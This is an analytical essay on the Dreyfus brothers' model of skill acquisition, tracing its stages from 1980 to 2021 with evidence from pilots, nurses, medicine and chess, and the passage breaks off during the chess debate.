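# Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's "Expertise in Real World Contexts" and the stages added to their skill model

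## From five stages to seven, 1980 to 2001

The Dreyfus skill model describes how adults acquire a skill in stages, from the novice, who follows rules, to the expert, who no longer needs them. Two brothers at the University of California, Berkeley, devised it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, taught at MIT from 1960 to 1968 and then at Berkeley until 2016, the year before his death (Eckerson, 2021, *Lessons About Teaching from Hubert Dreyfus*). He specialized in Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty and became well known for attacking claims made for artificial intelligence. Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician in Berkeley's department of industrial engineering and operations research, wrote books on dynamic programming, an optimization technique, and studied how far mathematics and computers can replace human decisions.

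Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's first list, from 1980, had five stages. In 2001 Hubert published a version with seven. "Peripheral Vision: Expertise in Real World Contexts", which the brothers published in Organization Studies in May 2005, describes five stages, but not the same five as the 1980 list.

### Pilots, emergencies and the Air Force

The model began as military research. In November 1978 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research sponsored a conference in San Francisco on how aircrews make decisions in emergencies. Lucaccini (1979) edited the talks as *Aircrew Emergency Decision Training*. Major Jack Thorpe of the sponsoring office described two ways of preparing pilots. Under the standard method, "Boldface", pilots memorized the emergency procedures printed in bold type in their flight manual and took frequent written tests on them. Situational Emergency Training, which the F-15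 fighter programme was developing, was meant for emergencies in which a good pilot has to modify the standard response. Thorpe wanted help in deciding which research to fund. Another speaker, Richard Davis, reported that major accidents had fallen over twenty-five years from about 60 to about 3 per 100,000 flying hours. Better hardware accounted for most of the drop, and human error was the next problem to tackle.

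The brothers also spoke at the conference, which the contractor Perceptronics had organized. They sorted performers into three levels (novice, proficient and master) and advised trainers to avoid maxims, rules of thumb that make sense only to someone who already knows the activity, because they thought maxims kept pilots from reaching mastery. They then expanded the three levels to five with Air Force funding. In a companion paper, they used the new stages to criticize a training proposal from Perceptronics, so the model was part of a practical dispute from the start.

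In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) systematized what performers report about how a task looks to them as they improve. They drew on David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's work on what chess players see, interviews with pilots, and instruction manuals. They ran no experiment of their own, and argued that laboratories strip out the familiar context on which skill depends.

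The brothers did borrow one laboratory result. People are shown four cards reading A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is A and 7, and very few people find it unaided. In 1972 experimenters recast the puzzle as a job in a post office, where any sealed envelope had to carry a certain stamp. Of 24 people, 22 solved the postal version and 7 solved an abstract one. The brothers took this to suggest that human intelligence rests on familiarity with concrete cases. On their view a learner starts with abstract rules and moves towards concrete experience, which reverses the order accepted by followers of the psychologist Jean Piaget. The result does show that familiarity helps people reason, but it has little bearing on whether highly skilled people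 have stopped using rules, as the upper stages of the model require.

### One driver, five stages

The version of the model most readers know comes from the brothers' book *Mind over Machine* (1986). Stuart Dreyfus (2004) condensed the book's first chapter in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, using a learner driver as an example throughout.

A novice driver learns context-free features, which are facts a beginner can recognize with no experience of driving, and rules that attach an action to each. One rule is to shift to second when the speedometer needle points to ten. She works out what to do much as a computer runs a program. But the car stalls if she follows the rule on a steep hill or with a heavy load.

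After some time on real roads she becomes an advanced beginner, who can hear when the engine is racing and when it is straining. No list of features captures those sounds, so somebody has to point out examples until she can recognize them herself. Then she can use a maxim, such as shifting up when the motor sounds like it is racing and down when it is straining. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) give a more modern example in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, that of slowing down and keeping back from a driver whose head is tilted towards a phone. For a while this experience makes driving harder, because she can recognize more and more things that might matter but has no sense of which of them do.

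Learners escape that overload by becoming competent. The driver learns to choose a perspective, a way of seeing the situation with a goal in view, so that she can focus on some elements and ignore the rest. Leaving the freeway on a curved off-ramp, she attends to her speed and forgets about the gears. She considers the road surface and how pressed she is for time, and may decide that she is going too fast. She then has to choose whether to ease off the accelerator, lift her foot altogether or brake, and exactly when. Rousse and Dreyfus point out that perspectives can also nest, since getting round the bend safely usually serves a broader plan, such as taking the quick route over the scenic one. No manual can list every situation and the perspective that suits it, so she has to choose without knowing that the choice will work. She therefore feels responsible for it, and is relieved when the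 car holds the road and shaken when it starts to skid. The brothers came to think that this feeling takes some learners beyond competence.

A proficient driver sees a situation from a particular perspective without having to choose it. Nearing a curve on a rainy day, she feels that she is going dangerously fast, while a competent driver would still be weighing speed, the banking of the road and the force of the turn. But the proficient driver must still decide what to do. Stuart Dreyfus's explanation is that the right reactions take longer to learn because there are far fewer ways of seeing what is going on than ways of reacting to it.

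With more experience, the expert learns to distinguish between situations that used to look alike and to respond to each kind differently. An expert driver lifts her foot off the accelerator and puts the right pressure on the brake without comparing alternatives. The brothers call this intuition, an immediate grasp of a situation, or of what to do in it, that comes from experience rather than inference.

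| Stage | What the driver notices | Where the perspective comes from | How she picks an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Context-free features, such as the speedometer reading | She has none | By rule |
| Advanced beginner | Also things that experience teaches, such as a straining engine | She has none | By rule and maxim |
| Competence | More of both than she can handle | She chooses it | By reasoning |
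| Proficiency | A whole situation in which some things stand out | It comes to her | By reasoning |
| Expertise | Fine differences between similar situations | It comes to her | By intuition |

The evidence for the last row includes a test in which the brothers had the international chess master Julio Kaplan add numbers, read aloud at about one a second, while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. Hubert also liked an Air Force example, which Zhang and Wang (2021) retell in *Dreyfus' Model of Skill Acquisition from the Perspective of Phenomenology*. Psychologists tracked the eye movements of instructor pilots in simulated flight and found that the instructors did not scan the instruments by the rules they taught, or by any other rule the psychologists could find. These are good reasons to doubt that experts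 consciously work through the beginner's rules. They are much weaker reasons to think that no calculation goes on at all, since Kaplan was one player and the instructors may have followed a rule that the psychologists did not find.

### What "mastery" meant in 1980

The 1980 list ran novice, competence, proficiency, expertise, mastery. Dreyfus and Dreyfus derived it from four mental functions, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form:

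- Recollection, which at first picks out only context-free features, comes to draw on experienced situations.
- Recognition, at first piecemeal, comes to take in whole situations.
- Decision changes from analytical to intuitive.
- Awareness changes from monitoring one's own performance to absorption in it.

The four functions always mature in that order. A novice has none of the sophisticated forms, and each later stage adds one, which is why the model had five stages.

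*Mind over Machine* kept five stages but changed the list to novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency, and expertise. In the 1980 model, a competent pilot can recognize that the plane is "high in the landing approach envelope" or close to stalling, which is roughly the skill of the later advanced beginner. "Competence" then became the name for the stage at which an overloaded learner deliberately picks a perspective and has to live with the result. The 1980 list had no such stage. Perspectives came with practice, at proficiency, and the brothers said nothing there about joy or regret. Anyone who reads that a trainee is "competent" on the Dreyfus scale therefore needs to know which version was used.

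The brothers later dropped mastery, the last of their 1980 stages. It had never been a further level of ability, since they wrote in 1980 that their model had no higher mental capacity than expertise. A master was an expert in a moment of intense absorption, performing above even her usual standard. Because she no longer needed principles, she could stop watching herself and put that energy into producing the right perspective and the right action almost at once. A year earlier, in *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models...*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979) had used the word more broadly. They described mastery as spontaneous action without awareness of identifying the situation or of remembering what to do, and they counted everyone as a master of their own language and of crossing the street. Both papers used the word for an expert's state of mind, but the mastery that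 returned in 2001 was something an expert still had to learn.

### Mastery and practical wisdom in *On the Internet*

Hubert Dreyfus's *On the Internet* (2001) is a short book about what people lose when they go online and, as he put it, leave their bodies behind. Its chapter on distance learning keeps the five stages of 1986 and adds mastery as a sixth and practical wisdom as a seventh. The psychologist Claus Elmholdt's review of the first edition, *Hubert Dreyfus: On the Internet*, gives the book's argument with page references.

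Mastery now depends on style, a person's characteristic way of approaching and handling problems. Dreyfus thought a style passes from one person to another only through apprenticeship, where the learner is around the master day after day and can imitate what no rule describes. His example was Wittgenstein, whose students picked up his way of questioning and even his gestures of puzzlement, and passed them on to their own students. But an apprentice has to develop her own style to become a master, because even a perfect imitation of Wittgenstein would not be enough.

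Dreyfus thought imitation could lead there if the apprentice worked under several masters, as Zhang and Wang report from the second edition of 2009. She picks up a different style from each, which forces her to begin forming her own, presumably because nobody can imitate two conflicting styles at once. He held that this applies to pure science and the humanities as much as to a craft.

Practical wisdom is Aristotle's *phronesis*, which Dreyfus defined in 2001 as a general capacity for doing "the appropriate thing, at the appropriate time, in the appropriate way". It is broader than expertise in driving or chess because it applies to the conduct of life. People also acquire it through apprenticeship, in this case to their parents and teachers, though Elmholdt reasonably objects that Dreyfus left out friends. They absorb the style of their culture, which is the way its members deal with themselves,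 with each other and with things. Children begin absorbing this style at birth, and it is so pervasive that people rarely notice it.

This makes practical wisdom an odd seventh stage. If a culture's style is the background to all other learning, a child has absorbed much of it before she is a novice at anything, so practical wisdom seems more like a precondition for the other stages than the last of them.

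Ian McPherson, in a 2005 paper on the seven stages, argued that mastery and practical wisdom make explicit some themes that the five-stage account already implied. He traced these themes partly to Aristotle and partly to Heidegger and Foucault on how cultures shape meaning and value. His argument has some support. When *Interview with Hubert Dreyfus* appeared in 1996, five years before the extra stages, its editors were already linking the five-stage model to ethics and to Aristotle. An expert driver who brakes by the right amount at the right moment on an off-ramp is also doing the appropriate thing at the appropriate time, though only in driving.

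McPherson counted the explicitness as a gain because it encourages learners to reflect, but he worried about relativism. If people discover what matters through their own commitments, within a world of meaning given by their culture, then what counts as "appropriate" may differ between such worlds, and practical wisdom gives nobody a way to judge between them. He wanted an account of how practical wisdom could coordinate people across these differences. The 2001 definition is open to this objection because it uses the word "appropriate" three times and leaves its meaning to upbringing. Dreyfus's remedy for the copyist suggests one possible reply. A person can live in more than one culture, as an apprentice can have more than one master, and may have to work out a way of her own. It is harder to say whether that would give her better judgment or only a third style. Dreyfus later made practical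 wisdom part of mastery, which left six stages.

### Why distance learning was supposed to stop at competence

Dreyfus added the two stages in an argument about education. Enthusiasts such as Lewis Perelman had promised in 1993 that technology could teach almost anyone anything, anywhere, to a "grade A" standard. Opponents insisted that students need to meet their teachers face to face. Dreyfus thought neither side had given a reason for its view, so he went through the stages to find one.

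In the second edition of *On the Internet*, Hubert Dreyfus (2009) grants that enthusiasts for distance learning are right about the early stages. Novices only consume information, which they can do alone at a terminal. Advanced beginners do better with a teacher beside them who points things out as they come up, but they can still learn with detachment, whether in person or at a distance. From competence onwards, students have to take risks and care how they turn out. Dreyfus thought the teacher's presence was decisive here because students imitate their teachers. They become detached if the teacher is detached and computer-like, but are drawn into taking risks if the teacher tries out daring interpretations in front of the class and takes objections seriously. The next stage, apprenticeship, requires a master to be physically present.

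In 2001, in a passage Elmholdt quotes, he concluded that unless telepresence can supply this coaching and daily contact with masters, people who study at a distance will get no further than competence. Expertise and practical wisdom would stay "completely out of reach" for them. He allowed that if technology could one day capture everything essential about bodily presence, people could in principle reach the highest stage by learning at a distance.

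Zhang and Wang point out that Dreyfus stops distance learners at the same stage as rule-following machines. In the model, rules suddenly lose their importance between competence and proficiency, rather than gradually as one would expect. Zhang and Wang suspect that he put the break there on purpose, to separate human expertise from machine expertise. If they are right, a limit meant for computers without bodies may not apply to students who have bodies but learn through a screen.

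Ward (2018), in *What's Lacking in Online Learning?*, makes a similar point while accepting the skill model. He grants that much of what people learn online is rigid and narrow, and that nobody gets past competence without emotional engagement. He had recently learned online how to type an umlaut, cook borscht and fix his washing machine, but could not have repaired a different machine. Still, he argues that on Dreyfus's own principles people cannot leave their bodies behind by going online, because all human understanding depends on the body. Merleau-Ponty, the philosopher on whom Dreyfus drew most here, described a blind man who feels the world at the tip of his cane and no longer notices the cane. A screen can work in the same way. The brothers had made this point in 1986, when they illustrated expertise with a teenager dodging missiles in a video game and air traffic controllers who see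 planes where others see dots on a display. Ward therefore wants teachers to design online courses that engage body and feeling, instead of giving up on them.

Dreyfus's prediction has also held up poorly. At the start of the second edition, he announced that distance learning had failed and that the major universities had given up on it, but Ward observes that the industry went on to grow considerably. That growth doesn't show that anyone became an expert online, though computer games come closer to showing it. Elmholdt pointed out that young people become extremely skilled at games in which both the practice and the tournaments happen online, with no master physically present. This is a counterexample to the claim that expertise always requires such a master, but it is a special case because, unlike student nurses, the players learn on a screen what they will later do on a screen.

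## The 2005 article: feeling, rules and organizations

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (2005), in *Peripheral Vision*, present five stages and call expertise the highest, although Hubert had published a seven-stage version four years earlier. They argue that rule-based expert systems, which are programs that reach conclusions by applying rules obtained from human specialists, cannot capture expertise, particularly medical expertise. Experts respond immediately and without reflection. They also deliberate when they have time, but to improve their intuition rather than replace it.

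The brothers also hold that the best way to avoid mistakes in organizations is to take responsibility for them when they occur, instead of trying to prevent them with foolproof rules. They warn that a bureaucratic society may lose expertise by relying too much on calculative rationality, which means deciding by applying rules to separately identified features of a situation. They explain their reasoning more fully in other papers, especially one from about 1997 on expert systems and Stuart's 2004 summary of the model.

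### Why experts hand over beginners' rules

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who promoted expert systems, thought that specialists reason with rules of thumb built up over years, and that a programmer should therefore be able to interview a specialist, write down the rules and give them to a machine. Feigenbaum knew that these interviews often went badly. When he suggested a rule, the specialist would agree, but then add that anyone who has seen enough patients or rocks or chip designs knows that it isn't true. He thought this happened because people stop noticing rules they have used for a long time, as they stop noticing the steps in tying a shoe.

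*From Socrates to Expert Systems* compares him to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for a rule for recognizing piety and got only examples. The brothers think experts can't state their rules because they no longer use any. An expert responds to a whole situation at once, so if an interviewer asks for her rules, she can only recall the ones she learned in school. A program that applies those rules quickly and without slips will outdo a human beginner, but it will be competent at best.

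Feigenbaum had complained that an expert's knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". The brothers reply that an expert does have all these special cases. Their 1979 Air Force report illustrates how the cases multiply. A pilot starts with one picture of a normal landing. It splits into separate pictures for a strong crosswind on a short runway and on a long one, and these split again by the plane's angle and height, until each picture calls for a single action.

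Part of the evidence comes from checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM collected rules from checkers masters and programmed a computer to follow them. The program once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail, and after 35 years of work Samuel said it could beat any amateur. The brothers' 1980 report cites research on judges who set bail and pass sentence. In the laboratory these judges followed the published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on what attorneys and probation officers recommended. So experts may not do what they say they do. But the judges may still have been following a rule in court, since "do what the probation officer recommends" is a simple rule.

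The interviews cannot settle the matter either, because experts would fail to state their rules whether they had forgotten them or had stopped using them. Hubert Dreyfus made another argument in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The philosopher Thornton (2010) reconstructs it in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*. Suppose a child has to pick out a red square. One rule is to count the sides, but then she needs a rule for what a side is, perhaps that its points lie on the shortest line between its ends, and another for finding the points. Each rule needs a further rule for applying it. At some level she must respond without a rule, and Dreyfus asks why she could not also do so at higher levels.

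This shows that expertise cannot consist entirely of rules, but not how large a part rules play, and an expert could still apply some without noticing. The brothers have a good case against building an expert system by interviewing experts, but a weaker one about how experts think. The first argument also doesn't apply to programs that learn from examples, which need no interviews.

### The instructor pilots

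Hubert Dreyfus's Air Force example, in which instructors' eyes did not follow the scanning rule they taught, seems to offer better evidence because it concerns what experts did rather than what they said. The closest match among Air Force studies is DeMaio, Parkinson and Thorpe's *Visual Scanning* (1976). Thorpe, then a captain, was apparently the officer who spoke for the sponsors at the brothers' 1978 conference, so the brothers could easily have heard of the study from him. If this study is the source of the story, the story was embellished in retelling.

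Twelve student pilots and twelve instructors looked at slides of the instrument panel of a T-37 training jet. Each slide appeared for two seconds, and the pilot pressed one lever if all was well and another if an instrument showed an error. The instructors were faster and more accurate. The researchers inferred the order of scanning from reaction times rather than eye tracking, assuming that a pilot who always checks the instruments in the same order will be slowest to notice an error on the last one. Such a pilot should show the same ranking of instruments by reaction time for large errors as for small ones. Four students and no instructors showed this pattern.

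That favours the brothers, since the better performers were less regular. But only a perfect match between the two rankings passed the statistical test, and two instructors came close, with correlations of 0.94. DeMaio and his colleagues also noted that instructors may have rechecked the dials out of habit, because in a real cockpit a reading can change as soon as the pilot looks away. Rechecking would hide a fixed order. The instructors were hardly teaching a rule, since they had instructions to present the pattern they demonstrated as an example and to encourage students to find what worked for them. The pattern was like a wagon wheel, with the pilot returning to the attitude indicator between the other instruments.

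Studies that did track eyes have had mixed results. In *Experienced pilots' eye motions exhibit greater structure*, Hedrih (2024) reports that more experienced British airline pilots had less random scan paths in a virtual-reality simulator. Robinski and Stein, in *Tracking Visual Scanning Techniques in Training Simulation for Helicopter Landing*, studied 33 military pilots because earlier research had found no consistent difference between experienced and inexperienced helicopter crews. Experienced pilots may well depart from the pattern in the manual, but these studies offer little support for the idea that they follow no pattern.

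### How joy and regret are supposed to teach

The brothers also explain how people move from rules to intuition through emotional involvement, which in the skill model means caring about the outcome of one's own choices. A novice can blame failure on the rules her teacher gave her, but a competent performer is responsible for the perspective she chose. According to Stuart Dreyfus, the joy or regret that follows strengthens perspectives that worked and inhibits those that did not. With enough of these experiences, she becomes proficient. Hubert Dreyfus, in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, writes that the emotions strengthen successful responses. Stuart's wording fits the stages better, because at the proficient stage only the perspective comes without deliberation.

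The brothers' example is a driver in a hurry who overtakes so dangerously that only the other driver's quick reaction prevents a crash. She might decide never to rush again, or adopt a stricter rule about when to pass. The brothers think this would leave her timid and stuck at competence. If she instead lets the fright sink in without asking what went wrong or why, she will be a little less likely to pass in similar situations and will have a better chance of becoming a relaxed expert. Stuart adds that neither fear of looking foolish nor the thrill of winning is enough. The learner has to brood over her choices and replay them step by step, though again without analysing them.

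He considers the objection that this is backwards, since one would expect a beginner to need passion and an expert to need a cool head. He answers that a beginner's passion affects only her motivation, because she follows rules and has no choice of her own to regret.

It is less clear why the learner has to feel anything. Strengthening what worked requires information about what worked, and in the same paper Hubert describes artificial neural networks that adjust after each error without any feelings. Perhaps people who care pay closer attention to results, and they might learn because of that attention rather than the feeling itself.

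Luck is a bigger problem. A driver who overtakes dangerously and gets away with it will feel pleased, and on this account her pleasure reinforces her bad judgment. The psychiatrist Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, describes an experiment in which people earn rewards for predicting whether a light will be red or green. The colour is random, but it is red 60 per cent of the time. People would do best by always predicting red, which would make them right 60 per cent of the time. Instead they predict red on about 60 per cent of trials and green on the rest, and are right only 52 per cent of the time. A learner who learns from each success and failure without asking whether it was luck could go wrong in much the same way.

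### What Benner found among nurses

Stuart relies on Patricia Benner, who applied the skill model to nursing, for the claim that detached learners stall. He cites her 1984 book for the finding that trainees who do not accept both the joy of good work and remorse for mistakes stop developing and eventually burn out. Benner (2022), in *From Novice to Mastery-II*, describes how she designed her later research with Tanner and Chesla. Nurses met in small groups, arranged by years in practice, and told two interviewers about clinical situations they had been in. The team had each interview transcribed before the next meeting so they could ask about anything unclear. They also observed some of the nurses at work and briefly asked them what they were doing.

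The stories often fit the model. One nurse whom Benner places at the competent stage goes home wondering what else she could have done, and speaks of guilt and fear over the one thing she might have missed. Another says, "You make a mistake and you can't erase it."

The most useful comparison is with nurses who had at least 20 years' experience but whom nobody regarded as mentors or consulted about difficult cases. Benner reports that nurses who lacked the skill of engaging with patients and their problems did not become experts. This is good evidence that years on the job are not enough, but weak evidence that detachment held these nurses back. The researchers met them after they had stalled, and two decades of frustrating work could have made them detached. Benner also counts involvement as part of expert nursing, so her experts would be more involved almost by definition.

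Jane Rubin, who led the analysis of this group, thought instead that their fundamental problem was not knowing the distinctions that expert nurses draw between better and worse care. She recommended a different kind of nursing education rather than psychotherapy or ethics courses. If she was right, their detachment may have resulted from their inability to see these distinctions. A proper test of the causal claim would measure involvement in new nurses and follow them for years, preferably with training that changed how involved they were.

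### What an organization can and cannot write down

Leibniz thought that a craftsman's unwritten know-how could be written down, since it was just a more complex and particular theory. Many organizations act on the same belief when they ask a senior engineer to document her job before she retires. If the Dreyfus brothers are right, the engineer's manual will be suited to her successor's first year. A database of her past cases would come closer to what she knows, but somebody has to choose the headings to file them under, and the brothers held in 1979 that an expert sees one situation as similar to another without being able to say in what respect.

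Some experts also have no time to look anything up. The psychologist Gary Klein estimated that fire commanders make about 80 per cent of their decisions in under a minute (cited in Yanow and Tsoukas, 2009, *What is reflection in action*). Expertise also does not always transfer to a new setting. Thornton draws on studies of anaesthetists at work, in which a consultant of 15 years felt like a fish out of water in an unfamiliar operating theatre. The same studies describe a case in which two official guidelines conflicted and the anaesthetist had to judge which to follow.

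The brothers' advice about mistakes follows from their account of emotion. People who follow a foolproof rule can blame the rule when something goes wrong, so they feel no regret and, on this view, learn nothing. An organization that tries to make mistakes impossible may therefore keep its staff from getting beyond competence. But the mistakes people learn from often harm someone else. The reckless driver learned from a near miss because another driver braked in time, but a patient cannot always prevent the harm from a medical mistake.

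The argument about bureaucracy starts from the fact that groups want explicit reasons, which they can discuss one element at a time. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems* the brothers imagine a ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets and the guns that fired them. If he testified only that he was sure this bullet came from this gun, the jury would disregard him. He has to point to individual marks and connect them by rules, and the brothers say he is no expert at that. Courts therefore come to favour witnesses who are good at producing arguments. The brothers find this ironic, because judges rarely explain why they chose one precedent over another.

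Selinger and Crease (2002), in *Dreyfus on expertise*, object that Hubert Dreyfus worries about how society affects experts but never about the harm experts might do to society. They think actual controversies over experts count against him. The ballistics witness illustrates their point, because a jury cannot tell whether his feeling of certainty is justified. The brothers would have the jury look at the witness's past record. This is sensible, but he may seldom find out for sure which gun fired a bullet, in which case he has no record to show.

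One of Benner's stories shows why an expert might want explicit evidence herself. At two in the morning, a nurse caring for a baby after heart surgery heard fluid in his lungs that had not been there at midnight. She tested his blood before waking the doctor, because she expected this doctor to be reluctant to act. The doctor listened and said that the noise was the stethoscope rubbing on the chest. An X-ray showed the lungs completely white. The doctor still had doubts and called a senior colleague, who ordered the drug the nurse had already requested, and the baby recovered after further emergency treatment. The nurse had heard correctly, but she needed a blood test and an X-ray to get action from a doctor who heard something else. The brothers call the doctor's error "tunnel vision" and advise experts to guard against it by consulting people with other views, but such consultation goes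 better when people can give reasons.

### Where simple rules do better

Luchins wrote in defence of clinical expertise, but he reports a 1972 study that counts against it. Pathologists coded features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula combining the features they had coded did predict survival. The brothers had written that experts have no expertise in evaluating separate elements, yet these experts were good at evaluating the elements and failed at the overall judgment, where their intuition should have helped most.

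The brothers could reply that a pathologist may never learn what happened to the patient, and so has nothing to rejoice in or regret. This is fair, but it means a hospital cannot tell from a specialist's title and years of practice whether her intuition is worth trusting. It has to ask whether she learns how her cases turn out.

Luchins also describes an attempt to bring a statistical rule into a hospital. Family-practice residents were sending 90 per cent of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, many of them unnecessarily. Researchers gave the residents a laminated card with a formula based on seven findings, then alternately took the cards away and handed them out again over a year. The residents' decisions improved once they had heard about the cards, even before receiving them, and stayed better after the cards were gone. The residents had learned what to look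 for without learning the formula.

This partly supports the brothers' view that learners need somebody to show them what matters. But Luchins adds that a two-step rule could have produced the same decisions: admit anyone with a particular abnormality on the heart tracing, and otherwise admit anyone whose main complaint is chest pain and who has some other abnormal finding. Nobody asked the residents what they were doing, so they may have been following a rule this simple without knowing it.

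Much like a checklist, the card directed attention to a few things and left the decision to the doctor. The skill model itself gives a reason to use checklists. An expert whose perspective is wrong may ignore something important as a result, and a short list can prompt her to look at it. The brothers argue against replacing expertise with rules, but most checklists aren't meant to replace it.

Expert judgment is still useful where a rule leaves something out. Luchins borrows an example from critics of clinical judgment. A formula predicts that a certain horse will win today's race, but a regular at the track knows that the horse broke its leg this morning. His other evidence is less persuasive. The 405 American hospitals that followed clinical protocols most closely included none of the 17 on a magazine's honour roll of the best. That might show that protocols miss what makes a hospital good,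 or only that reputation and protocol-following are different things.

Adolfo Peña (2010) raised a broader objection in Medical Education Online. He accepts that the skill model may partly explain how people acquire some skills, but doubts that it explains clinical ones, because solving a clinical problem draws on implicit and explicit knowledge together. He also wants more scrutiny of the idea that experts work from intuition rather than reason. The example of the nurse with the blood tests supports his view, since she noticed the change by ear and then looked for measurements.

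Other research on medical training suggests the same. Norman (2005) concludes that expertise lies in having several representations of knowledge available, and recommends deliberate practice with many examples, which builds both concepts and a stock of solved problems. In the brothers' model, experts need the solved problems but have little use for the concepts. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) treats the switch from quick judgment to effortful analysis as a central part of expertise. The brothers also write that experts deliberate if they have time, but they give deliberation a smaller role.

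Medical schools still use the model despite all this. It was the most cited theory in *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, a review of how doctors learn emergency procedures. The review also found that the model gives little concrete guidance on how closely to supervise a trainee at each stage. Hospitals need that guidance because trainees learn from their mistakes, and someone has to decide when they can work without a senior doctor in the room.

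## Mastery revised, 2008 to 2021

After 2005 the Dreyfus brothers shifted their attention from trainees to experts, and asked what an expert can still learn. Their first answer was "Beyond Expertise: Some Preliminary Thoughts on Mastery", a 2008 chapter in a volume honouring the psychologist Steinar Kvale. Hubert gave a similar account a year later in the second edition of *On the Internet*. Stuart returned to the subject in 2021, four years after Hubert's death, in a chapter written with the Berkeley philosopher B. Scot Rousse. By then the seven stages of 2001 had become six, with mastery at the top.

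### What became of practical wisdom

The second edition, in 2009, no longer gave practical wisdom its own stage. According to Zhang and Wang's summary, Hubert put it under mastery, alongside the master's own style and new ways of seeing her field. Practical wisdom fits badly there, because every child absorbs a culture without trying, whereas mastery of a field is rare and takes deliberate effort from someone who is already an expert.

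By 2021 the term was no longer in the model. Rousse and Dreyfus keep the cultural background but put it before the first stage, which is a better place for it than the end of the list. Nobody gives a novice driver a rule for working out that a mirror shows what is behind her, or for telling trucks from motorcycles, because she learned these things growing up. Everyday social abilities, such as greeting a colleague or ordering in a crowded restaurant, now count as ordinary expertise.

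The revised model lost practical wisdom, which had applied to a whole life and let the brothers ask whether a brilliant surgeon should stop working and go home. In the 2021 version, a master is someone who has mastered a particular skill, and the model no longer covers whether that skill is worth the time. Hubert did not abandon the subject, which Zhang and Wang find again in his late book *All Things Shining*.

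Apprenticeship also became less important. In the 2001 account, a future master had to spend her days beside masters and imitate them. In the 2021 account, experts become masters largely through their own experiments, and mentors mainly help learners through the earlier stages. This removes one of Hubert's reasons for thinking that distance learners could never reach the highest stage.

### How an expert becomes a master

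An expert who wants to do better looks for opportunities that an expert satisfied with what normally works misses. When a familiar situation comes up, she holds back her usual response and deliberately chooses another perspective. She has never acted from that perspective before, so no action comes with it and she has to choose one. Rousse and Dreyfus compare her to a proficient performer, who also has to choose what to do. But she seems closer to a competent performer, who chooses both the perspective and the action.

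She will probably do worse for a while, so the brothers expected people to experiment mostly in practice sessions and rehearsals. If the new approach works, her pleasure makes it more likely to occur to her again, just as joy and regret drove the earlier stages. Eventually the new perspective and action come without effort, a result Rousse and Dreyfus call "enhanced expertise". They imagine a professional basketball player known for his three-point shots, who must have done this countless times in practice and replayed the successes in his mind afterwards.

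Zhang and Wang describe a second route to mastery from the 2009 book. An expert sometimes has to respond to a new situation with no time to think, and afterwards she dwells on the result without analysing it, much as the brothers wanted the reckless driver to do after her near miss. This is hard to distinguish from an ordinary expert gaining experience.

The first route is more distinctive, and it almost reverses what the brothers meant by mastery in 1980. A master was then an expert so absorbed in the task that she had stopped watching herself. Rousse and Dreyfus still recognize periods of such absorption, which athletes call being "in the zone", but they don't count them as a stage, and they presume that people temporarily stop learning directly from experience during them. A future master has to interrupt her absorption and make deliberate choices, which the model had treated as a sign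 of the lower stages.

### Fosbury's jump

High jumpers once had to land on their feet or with great care. Deep foam mats made this unnecessary, but many athletes may have seen the foam as a minor convenience. Dick Fosbury saw that it let him jump differently and land on his shoulders and back. He won the Olympic gold medal with this jump in 1968 and permanently changed the style of the sport.

In the model's terms, the foam was central from Fosbury's perspective, though marginal from the usual one. The rest of the mechanism would have him hold back the jump that came naturally to him and ask what the foam made possible. He would have no practised movement for this idea, so he would have to work one out, clearing lower bars in the meantime. The successful jumps would feel good, and in time the new movement would come as easily as the old one had.

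Rousse and Dreyfus give only the beginning and end of Fosbury's story. They don't say whether he had been an expert at the standard jump, and their mechanism requires that he was, because otherwise he had no expert response to hold back. A jumper who was never much good at the old technique would have had less to lose by trying another. They also chose Fosbury as an example because he succeeded. Other athletes may have held back their usual technique, tried something strange and got worse.

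Two musicians illustrate the same idea. Unlike an acoustic guitar, an electric guitar can sustain a note, and B. B. King was among the first to build his playing around this, making the guitar "sing" in his solos. Drummers had used a second bass drum for passing flourishes before Billy Cobham composed whole rhythms around the interplay between the two drums.

These people changed their fields, which is the kind of mastery the 2021 chapter emphasizes. For a fuller account of how an individual improves, Rousse and Dreyfus refer readers to the 2008 chapter. An individual can improve without changing the field. The basketball player may become superb at a shot that everyone already takes without changing the game. Someone who had invented Fosbury's jump in a back garden and never competed would have learned as much as he did without affecting the sport. Whether a field changes depends partly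 on rivals, rules and equipment.

The other five stages describe how a task looks to one performer, so only personal mastery could be a stage in the same sense. But personal mastery results in more expertise, so it seems to be a way of continuing to learn rather than a higher level. Rousse and Dreyfus's table of the stages ends at expertise.

### The argument over chess

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, thinks the model is wrong about experts. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012), he argued that chess players combine intuition with deliberate search through possible moves and replies. He thought Hubert had made too little of search. He also disagreed with Montero and Evans, who held that even intuitive moves are rational because players can justify them.

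Gobet (2018) was blunter in *The Future of Expertise*, writing that the brothers denied that experts search or analyse, and that they ignored the evidence from chess. He added that future historians would have to explain how a theory so contrary to data and common sense had become so influential.

The evidence came from Adriaan de Groot, whose work the brothers had used in 1980. De Groot showed strong players a position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. According to Gobet, in every record of this experiment in de Groot's book, the player searches through possible moves.

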